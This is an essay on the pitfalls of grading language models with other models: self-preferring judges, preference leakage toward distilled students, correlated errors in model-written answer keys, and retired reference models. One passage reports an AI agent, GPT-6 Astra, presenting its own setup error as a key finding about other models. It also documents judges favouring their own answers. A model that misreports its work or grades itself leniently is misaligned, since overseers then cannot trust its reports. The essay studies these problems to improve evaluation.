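*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. Because both rankings are of the same answer, its quality can't explain the gap. The size of the gap also did not rise or fall with the quality of the judges' answers.

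The result also depended on how the study measured bias. On a five-point scale, one judge, Terra, scored its own answer 0.75 points lower than other judges did, the most negative difference for any judge. Yet Terra ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors, which is possible if it scores all answers strictly.

The studies suggest that self-preference is real for some judges on open-ended work, small where a program can check the result, and easy to overestimate. Using a more capable judge may not remove it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and could worsen it. Feng's *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that stronger models are better judges overall, but their accuracy drops more when their own answers are wrong.

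A judge that occasionally favors its own answers can remove a large share of a small model's wins, because the small model has few to begin with. Suppose the small model's answers are better than the reference's on 20 prompts out of 100, and the judge wrongly prefers its own answer on five of those 20 but judges the rest correctly. The judge is right on 95% of the prompts, but the small model loses a quarter of its wins, and its win rate falls from 20% to 15%.

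### Judges that taught the models they grade

A judge may also favour models that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced its title term for the inflated score a model gets when its judge is the same as, or related to, the model that generated its training data. Distilled models tend to inherit their teacher's style, and a judge with a similar style scores it higher.

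When the reference overrates the answers of a model it taught, it can distort a comparison between small models more than when it overrates its own. Suppose two small models should each score 0.80 of the reference's score. If the reference overrates its own answers by 5%, both fall to about 0.76 and remain tied. If it instead overrates the answers of a model it taught by 5%, that model rises to 0.84 and the other stays at 0.80.

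To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged the trained copies against each other on prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

Their preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers. If WR(i, j) is the win rate of teacher i's student when teacher j judges, the excess for that student is

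[WR(i, i) − A] / A, where A = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

The score for a pair of teachers is the average of the two students' excesses. For two evenly matched students, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is. The table shows the averages over the two benchmarks:

| Teachers, who also judged | Leakage with Mistral 7B students, % | Leakage with Qwen2.5 14B students, % |
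|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The highest result was 37.1%, for the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard. If those students were evenly matched, changing the judge would lower a student's win rate from 69% to 31%.

The method detects only differences between two judges, so the near-zero scores in the bottom row don't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased toward their own students. If both judges favor the same style, each would reward both students for it, and the score would be zero even though both students would have an advantage over an outside model.

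When Li and colleagues trained students of different sizes from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen 3 families, the smallest in each family, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had the highest leakage scores. They suggest that small models learn mainly the surface features that recur in the training data, such as format. If so, having a small distilled model graded by its teacher would be close to the least fair way to score it.

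Leakage can also pass through an intermediate model. Li and colleagues trained a Mistral model on a judge's answers, then used that model to train another. The second student had a leakage score of 19% to 22%, close to the 23.6% for direct students of the judge. The score was lower when the judge was a different model from the teacher's family. It was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. Noisier judging may explain some of that drop, since it pulls all win rates towards 50%.

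The training method also mattered. Students that learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, instead of from its answers, scored 5.2%. When Li and colleagues mixed a teacher's answers with human writing or other models' output, leakage rose with the teacher's share of the data, and they found no safe threshold. To check for leakage, an outsider therefore needs to know where a model's training data came from, which developers often don't publish.

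Li and colleagues also looked for the effect on public leaderboards, but the evidence is weak. Three sizes of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on Chatbot Arena, where people voted. Differences between the two sites' prompts could easily explain a gap of that size.

### Their own work against better human work

The research group Epoch AI has compared models with humans on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to human work that Epoch judged better.

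A model that grades its own work might overlook its own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If it didn't recognise its mistake while writing up the experiment, it might well miss it again when grading the report.

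Epoch's comparison covers only a few kinds of work, and its staff set the standard. But it tests the most important case for a reference model used as a grader, in which someone else has done the job better than the model did.

### Other judges, panels and hidden names

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different developer. Li and colleagues' results support this, since leakage shrank as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. Switching to another model from the same company may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family, as well as unrelated models that behave like them. A judge from another company can also share the first judge's preferences if both learned from the same commercial model's outputs.

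Replacing a biased frontier judge with a weak independent one may make the ranking less accurate. Jayarao and colleagues tested three small Qwen 3 models on a set of hard comparisons between chat answers. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the better answer 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. The largest, with 4 billion, did so 60% of the time, or 79% when it reasoned first.

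Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of each judge's bias. In the medical study, the most biased judge ranked its own answer 2.94 places too high. On a panel of five, averaging the ranks would reduce that to about 0.6 places. Excluding each judge from the vote on its own answer would remove the rest, but then each model would be scored by a different set of judges. A harsh judge would lower every model's score except its own, so evaluators would need to put the judges' marks on a common scale before averaging them.

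Panels do less about errors that the judges share. If every judge has the same error variance, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, averaging k judges leaves a share

r + (1 − r)/k

of the original variance. At r = 0.5, five judges still have 60% of one judge's error variance, and no panel, however large, gets below 50%. A preference for long answers that all the judges have in common would remain in full.

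Evaluators can also hide which model wrote each answer, because labels can affect the verdict. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries from one of their two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even though another model or a person had written it. The swap had no clear effect on the second collection. When Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence attributing an answer to a named model or a human expert, Qwen 3 4B kept its verdict 91% of the time. It kept its verdict 89% of the time after an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter, so distraction could explain much of the names' apparent effect.

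Removing names leaves the style of the answers, which is enough to cause preference leakage. Li and colleagues' judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but still favoured them. The answers did carry detectable traces of their teachers, since a small program trained to tell three teachers' students apart was right 82% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, leakage between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising only the wording reduced it to 11.2%.

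But rewriting did not help in a second test, which used human preferences. Li and colleagues collected pairs in which a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, had written one of the answers. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 percentage points with no remedy. Paraphrasing the answers raised it slightly, to 18.7, and a prompt intended to reduce the bias raised it to 18.3. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered it to 15.6. Adjusting GPT-4's scores afterwards, using a held-out set of examples, worked best and lowered it to 7.3. Feng also found that disguising who wrote an answer can make judges more accurate, but that some alterations don't help.

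### Checking the judge against people

Human labels can correct a judge without anyone having to know why it is biased. Suppose a judge marks 5,000 of a model's answers and accepts 80% of them. People then check a random 200 of the answers. On those 200, the judge accepted 82% and the people accepted 74%, so the judge was too generous by 8 points. The corrected score is

80 + (74 − 82) = 72%

This gives the right result on average, however biased the judge is. The checks have to cover each model separately, because a judge may score its own student 8 points too high but score a competing model accurately.

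The judge's accuracy determines how many human labels the method saves. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If machine verdicts are effectively free and the evaluator gives them the best possible weight, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls to

1 − ρ²

of the number needed without a judge. A judge whose verdicts have no correlation with people's saves nothing. To halve the labels, ρ has to be about 0.71.

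Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The correction works best if the judge catches all ten of the model's errors and its own ten errors are all rejections of good answers. Even then, only half of the answers it rejects are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, so an evaluation that would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs about 560. If the judge is equally likely to misgrade good and bad answers, the evaluation needs about 610.

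The limit matters much less when a frontier model grades a much weaker one, because the judge is then more accurate than the model. If the same judge still grades 90% of answers correctly and a small model gets only half of the questions right, the small model makes 50 errors in 100 answers and the judge makes 10, so most of the judge's rejections are correct. In this case, ρ² is 0.64, and the evaluation needs 360 human labels instead of 1,000. If the judge is right 95% of the time, it needs 190.

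Those savings depend on the judge grading the small model's answers as accurately as other models' answers. Preference leakage makes that less likely if the judge was also the small model's teacher. The savings also shrink as the small model improves. If it scored 90% on the same questions and the first judge was still right 90% of the time, the number of labels needed would go back up from 360 to about 610.

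## What happens when the reference model's answers are the answer key?

With a model-written answer key, every disagreement counts as an error, whereas a judge can accept an answer that differs from the one it would have written.

Evaluators use model-written answer keys in several ways. Some have a model label more material than people could. For *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, GPT-4.1 labelled 48,389 texts because the human-labelled set was too small to train other programs. The paper warns that such labels "validate scalability, not truth". Others give a judge a model-written reference answer to mark against. Sun, Li and colleagues used GPT-4's answers this way in *The Critique of Critique* (2024). Still others report agreement with a named model as accuracy. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of cheap grading programs, computes its main accuracy figures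 against labels from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Super-v1.5.

A reference model that repeats its own answers scores 100% against a key made from them. A smaller model's agreement with that key is therefore already a relative score, with the reference at 1.0, and doesn't need to be divided by the reference's score.

### Two models that both score 86

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no items and the reference model answers 90 of them correctly. An evaluator uses its answers as the key.

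Model A is right on 95 items, and its errors are independent of the reference's. On average, both models are right on 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 items and both are wrong on 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. When both are wrong on a yes/no question, they give the same answer, so A agrees with the key on 86 items.

Model B, distilled from the reference, answers only 80 items correctly. Its 20 errors include 8 of the reference's 10. B disagrees with the reference on the 12 items that only B got wrong and the 2 that only the reference got wrong, and agrees on the other 86. With the reference's answers as the key, B therefore scores 86, and A's 15-point lead disappears.

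| Model | Correct answers | Mistakes shared with the key | Correct answers marked wrong | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless model | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| A | 95 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 86 |
| B | 80 | 8 | 2 | 86 |
| Copy of the reference | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

Each row follows the same rule, which also holds for questions with more than two options:

score against the key = correct answers + shared mistakes − correct answers marked wrong

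If the reference model answers 90% of the questions correctly, a model that answers all of them correctly scores 90%. Correct answers can't earn more than that, so any higher score includes points for repeating the reference's mistakes.

A model can gain credit for making the same mistake as the reference model, or lose credit for a correct answer, only on items where the answer key is wrong. A key with a 10% error rate can therefore move a model's score by at most 10 percentage points in either direction, and the gap between two models by at most 20.

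### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

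These figures may be slightly too high, because official keys contain errors too. If two models both correctly answer a question for which the key is wrong, their agreement is counted as a shared mistake.

Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate HELM model from each of several companies and used its answers as the key. Scoring against each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the reference model and understated that of stronger ones. Where the reference model is wrong, the key marks correct answers wrong and marks mistakes right if they match the reference model's. A weaker model gives few correct answers on those items and makes many mistakes that could match. The overstatement was often largest for models from the reference model's own company.

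A judge model can have the same effect without a written key, by checking answers against what it learned in training. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B mark answers this way. It marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

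Models might share mistakes because some wrong options are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for this. They ran 38 models five times on each question from ten benchmarks, and for every pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers would coincide anyway. Pairs still failed together more than expected. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, the excess averaged 0.167 for pairs whose writing was most similar in structure and 0.086 for those whose writing was least similar. Part of the excess may come from questions that are hard for every model, since the measure combines failing on the same question with choosing the same wrong answer.

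Taking the key from another company's model may not help much at the frontier. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared only models from different developers, and found that mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged pairs of answers, the correlation between their errors was 0.42 for frontier judges from different companies, 0.40 for Gemini judges, and only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. If models' own answers follow the same pattern, a key from one frontier model would favour other companies' frontier models over an unrelated open-weight model.

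How much models' errors overlap varies a good deal. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, errors correlated at an average of 0.90 among eight models but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini.

When several models vote on the answer key, the mistakes they share remain in it, as they do with a panel of judges. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written and checked by people. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%, so its answers would have made a better key than the vote.

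Even unanimous agreement among models is weak evidence that an answer is correct. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items, or 5.7%. Independent errors at equal rates would produce that many only if each model were wrong on 49% of the items, barely better than random guessing. In *NepPlural* (2026), models labelled Nepali comments about migration by the kind of person speaking. They agreed with one another, but they assigned a type to many comments that human annotators had left without one. A check based only on agreement between models would have passed those labels.

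### Benchmarks that favour their author

Some developers have a model write the whole test, questions included. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to all seven. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of the group. They then subtracted the same ratio on a human-written benchmark:

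self-bias = (own score / group average on its own test) − (own score / group average on the human test)

The average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore seem about 10% better than average on its own test.

Most of the bias came from the answer key. When Yuan and colleagues kept the human-written questions and replaced only the answers with a model's own, the bias was 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. They attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong labels, and the rest to the choice of topics and the style of the questions. Those shares are approximate. The three mathematics components add up to 0.137, more than the 0.103 they are meant to explain, so they must overlap. The researchers also measured the effect of topics using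 OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators, so that measurement itself relied on a model-written key.

Their remedy has models check one another's labels, reword one another's questions and share topic ideas. It also gives less weight to tests whose results differ from the combined result. On average, it raised the correlation between model-written and human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

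A model can favour itself even when the test has no answer key. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several less widely used languages, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written each set graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first. Claude placed its own translations 0.55 places higher than the other two models did, GPT-4.1 0.29 places and Gemini 0.26. When the translations were scored with a separate translation metric instead, these advantages shrank to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.12. Some of the advantage therefore seems to come from the texts, and more from the grading.

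In a second experiment, which used general chat prompts, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues describe the bias in English as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 ranked itself 0.21 places too high in English, almost the same as its 0.22 in Bemba.

The results were better for weaker models. All three frontier models put the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B in the same order, though GPT-4.1 ranked Qwen somewhat lower than the others did. This supports using a frontier model to write tests for much weaker models from other companies. The experiment did not include a student model distilled from the model that wrote the test.

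### Imperfect standards in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test against a reference standard, an established test whose results they treat as the truth. Suppose the standard for an infection is a laboratory culture that misses some cases. If a more sensitive genetic test detects those cases, the researchers will count the correct detections as false positives.

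One correction uses the standard's error rates, which researchers have to know from other evidence. It assumes that, given a patient's true condition, the two tests make errors independently. In medicine the calculation keeps missed infections and false alarms separate, but the yes/no example needs only one accuracy for each model. If the key's accuracy is r and the tested model's is s, their expected agreement, a, is

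a = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)

Solving for s gives

s = (a + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

For a score of 86% against a key that is 90% accurate, the formula gives 0.76/0.80, or 95%. That is right for model A but 15 points too high for model B, which shares most of the key's errors and so breaks the assumption. For the copy of the reference, the formula gives 112.5%, which is impossible, so the error is at least obvious.

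*BERT-as-a-Judge* makes a different assumption: whether a grading program agrees with the key is independent of whether the key is right. For yes/no labels, that gives

s = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

and turns the same 86% into 79%. This is close to B's true accuracy, because the key is right on about nine-tenths of the items where B agrees with it and nearly as many of those where B disagrees. For A, it is 16 points too low. The same score can therefore be corrected to 95% or to 79%, and the agreement figure alone gives no way to choose. With a more accurate key the two methods come closer together. If the key is 97.5% accurate and the measured score is 90%, they give 92% and 88%.

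If a person rechecks only the items on which the model and the key disagree, any mistakes the two share go undetected. A gets credit for its correct answers, which raises its score to 95.5, but B would get 88 instead of 80, and the copy would keep its 100. Medical statisticians call this shortcut discrepant analysis and have criticised it because it makes the new test look better than it is. Checking a random sample of all the items avoids the problem, just as it does when people correct a judge.

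### Imitating ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested claims like Vicuna's by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

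Tests with independent answer keys gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on 6,000 similar questions and answers written by ChatGPT raised the score to 27. The models could learn a narrow task by imitation, but they learned mostly style from general conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without imitation training also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the one with the most imitation training did so 81% of the time.

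An evaluator who used ChatGPT's answers as the reference would have seen the imitation model improve steadily. Its word overlap with ChatGPT rose from 19.5 to 42.5 as the training data grew. A second answer from ChatGPT itself scored 49.2, so the imitation model went from 0.40 to 0.86 of ChatGPT's own score, even though imitation training had lowered scores on Natural Questions.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that small developers should work on better base models instead of imitation. Later work showed that distillation can improve a small model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, much better than a model of the same size trained by trial and error with automatic rewards. Style can't explain the student's score, because every AIME answer is a whole number that a program can check.

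The amount and kind of training data help explain the difference. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained its Qwen-based students on about 800,000 examples. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student scored 59% on AIME, while a student of the same size trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples scored 23%. But small datasets can work well with a larger model. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a small distillation set improved a 32-billion-parameter model more than trial-and-error training did.

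The 2023 result for factual knowledge has held up better. *TraceForge* (2026) trained students on five versions of a distillation dataset. The students' coding scores differed by more than 60 points, but their scores on three knowledge tests stayed within 1.6 points. Distillation can therefore produce large, real gains in some skills and very small ones in others. Measuring agreement with the teacher can't distinguish those gains from copied style or mistakes, so a distilled model needs to be scored against an answer key that its teacher did not write.

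### When a model-written key is good enough

The main argument for model-written keys is that they take less work. The Colombian law benchmark took five workshops, extra questions from a legal team and three specialist reviewers to produce 1,042 items, and the team edited 93% of them before approval. Even so, one item kept an answer option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". A human-written key is also imperfect, and a model may produce a comparable one in an afternoon.

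Sun and colleagues ran an early test of such keys, in which GPT-4 graded written feedback on models' answers, claim by claim. GPT-4 first wrote reference answers to 100 questions, which two postgraduate students rated 6.51 out of 7 on average. With the reference answers, GPT-4 correctly judged 89.1% of the claims in human-written feedback and 88.0% of those in model-written feedback. When it worked out the answer and judged the claim in a single step, the figures fell to 86.4% and 81.5%.

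So a reference answer helped, even one from the same model. But a high rating from two students doesn't show what share of the answers was correct. The people who supplied the correct verdicts also worked from GPT-4's reference answers, which may have raised GPT-4's measured accuracy.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* reports a more direct check, in which people reviewed 3,212 of Nemotron's labels and agreed with 97.5% of them. If the people were right, a key with that error rate can move a score by at most 2.5 points and the gap between two scores by at most 5. That key is accurate enough to show that a model scoring 60% is worse than one scoring 80%, whatever mistakes they share with the key. Ranking models that score 95% and 96% with the same certainty would require a key with an error rate below 0.5%.

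Evaluators don't need a model to write the answer key when a program can calculate the answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used computed keys for questions about perovskite solar cells and tested judges on 4,530 answers. Without the key, two open-weight judges, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Giving judges the key made far more difference than changing which judge was used.

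## Can a commercial model stay fixed as a standard?

A commercial model may give different answers next year, or its owner may have withdrawn it, whereas a program that calculates an answer key will still produce the same key. A good standard stays the same, anyone can use it to check a result, and its users agree on the conditions. SPEC's old servers come close, because SPEC publishes their running times and nobody needs to own a Sun Fire V490 to calculate a score. But evaluators often need a commercial model to answer new prompts, and it runs only on computers that its owner controls.

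### From March to June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If each model's accuracy is divided by GPT-4's from the same month, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.59 to 1.49. A third model that scored 60% both times would have risen from 0.71 to 1.17.

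Another test gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems and asked for only code. Between the March and June versions, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the first version of the study had not checked whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version passed 52%. A small model that passed 35% would have scored 0.67 relative to GPT-4 in March. In June it would have scored 3.5 if the evaluator left the marks in and 0.50 if the evaluator removed them.

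The first version of the study used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 non-primes and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "not prime". They concluded that neither version could do the task. In the revised study, which used both primes and non-primes, the March version got 70% of the primes and 98% of the non-primes right, so it was not just guessing. But many of those non-primes had an obvious factor such as 2 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with any factor below 30.

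They argued more broadly that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that this was not evidence of lost ability. That is a good defence of GPT-4, but it doesn't help anyone who reported other models' scores as a fraction of GPT-4's, because a benchmark score measures behaviour.

### What a dated name guarantees

The two GPT-4 versions had dated names, so an evaluator could keep using the March one for as long as OpenAI offered it. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide still advises developers to choose a dated version for consistent behaviour. Its example is the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will shut down in January 2027.

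According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each full model name refers to one fixed set of weights, and an updated model gets a new name. The short aliases of some older models are an exception, because they point to the latest dated version. The software around a model can also change, including the safety classifiers that screen requests and the sampling logic that picks each word from the model's predictions. Anthropic says these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. If a stricter classifier blocked some of a benchmark's prompts, the reference model's score would fall even though its weights were the same.

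Google's model names are less dependable. On October 8, 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluator who reran an old script would get the newer model's answers under the older model's name. On Google's cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google. This is more useful to an evaluator because it prevents an accidental switch.

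### When the owner withdraws the model

Most of the commercial models that have served as references in well-known benchmarks are already gone. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's list of changes and a newer list from OpenAI:

| Model | Use as a reference | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | Anchor for the first Arena-Hard | March 26, 2026 |
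| GPT-4-1106-preview | Anchor for AlpacaEval | March 26 or October 23, 2026 (OpenAI lists both) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | One of WildBench's three anchors | April 20, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arena-Hard 2.0's anchor for creative writing | June 1, 2026 |
| o3-mini | Arena-Hard 2.0's anchor for hard prompts | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-5 nano | Commercial baseline for Sassella and colleagues | December 11, 2026 |
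| GPT-4.1 | Source of the labels in *Not in My Backyard* | January 14, 2027 |

OpenAI also scheduled GPT-4 Turbo, another of WildBench's anchors, for shutdown in October 2026. The third anchor, Llama 2 70B, is an open-weight model, so anyone with a copy can still run it. Developers retire the models being tested too, as Anthropic did on October 28, 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models on WildBench.

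Providers can retire a model at short notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but it gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises 60 days. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on November 30, 14 months after the date in the model's name. Opus 5.5, the reference in the Ergo example, should remain available until at least September 22, 2027.

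Some models are still running but not open to everyone. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. In September 2026 Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models on its developer service to existing users. Arena-Hard's recommended judge is one of those models, so a new research group may not be able to run the benchmark as its designers intended.

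Some commercial models remain available after they are retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still grants access on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has promised to preserve its models' weights, but not to keep every model available, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. These arrangements might suit a laboratory with a long-running study, but they don't give the public a standard.

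### Stored answers and new prompts

After a model is shut down, evaluators can't run new prompts on it, but they still have the answers they saved. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, so anyone can still re-score the answers under different rules. Narayanan and Kapoor used this data to show that GPT-4 listed the possible factors of a number without testing them. But they had to run the models to try numbers that weren't prime. OpenAI has since shut down all four versions or scheduled them for shutdown, so repeating that second check would depend on special access.

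How much an evaluator loses when the reference model shuts down depends on the model's role. If it is a denominator, an anchor or the source of an answer key, its saved answers are enough as long as the prompts stay the same. Arena-Hard, for example, can keep using o3-mini's answers indefinitely. But an evaluator who replaces a faulty question, or wants to average more attempts to reduce noise, has to run the model again. If the reference is the judge, it has to score each new model's answers, so after it shuts down, nobody can add a model to the leaderboard under the same judge.

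Evaluators also need to keep the answers on their own computers. OpenAI made the tests on its hosted evaluation platform read-only on October 31, 2026, and scheduled the platform to close a month later.

### Settings that move the denominator

Even a fixed model can have several scores on one test. Chen and colleagues asked models to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. They asked with and without an instruction to think step by step:

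| March 2023 version | GPT-4, % | GPT-3.5, % | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 27.0 | 32.2 | 1.19 |
| With the instruction | 83.6 | 30.6 | 0.37 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt tripled GPT-4's score, and GPT-3.5 went from slightly better than the reference to much worse. Newer models often reason without being prompted, but they have a setting for reasoning effort. Setting it to high raised o3-mini's Arena-Hard score from 50 to 66.1.

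On longer tasks, results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by up to 11%, and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. If these are percentage points, a reference that scored 70% with one scaffold might score 59% with another. A smaller model that scored 50% would then go from 0.71 to 0.85 of the reference's score.

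Using the same scaffold for every model gives the fairer comparison, while using each company's own product shows what a customer could get. Both are reasonable, but a ratio is hard to interpret if one score comes from the shared scaffold and the other from a company's product. The interface through which a program sends its requests can also affect the score. Epoch AI cites a finding by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

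Researchers may be unable to recreate a test's conditions even when they are stated. Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0.1. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. Google marked the same setting for removal in July.

### Moving to a stronger reference

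Suppose a small model scores 65% and the reference 85%, a ratio of 0.76. If a new reference scores 95%, the ratio falls to 65/95 = 0.68, though the small model has not changed. Beam's rescaled scores fell in the same way whenever its developers chose a stronger upper reference.

To link the two scales, an evaluator runs both references on the same items under the same conditions. On a single benchmark,

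new ratio = old ratio × (old reference's score / new reference's score)

which here gives 0.765 × 85/95 = 0.68. Anyone who has the original 65% can simply divide it by 95%. The link is useful when only the ratio survives, or when the benchmark's items change along with the reference. In that second case the old reference has to attempt the new items, so the evaluator must do it before the shutdown. OpenAI gives its customers similar advice, which is to run representative requests on both models before switching.

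The factor that links the old and new references, 85/95 = 0.895, has a standard error of about 0.03 with 200 items and independent errors. This error shifts all the converted scores together, so it can wrongly put them above or below newer scores. If an evaluator changes the reference four times, with 200 fresh items and similar scores each time, the combined conversion has about twice the error of a single one.

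Averages across several benchmarks need a separate factor for each benchmark. Suppose the old reference scored 85% and 50% on two tests and the new one scores 95% and 80%:

| Model | First test, % | Second test, % | Average, old reference at 1.0 | Average, new reference at 1.0 |
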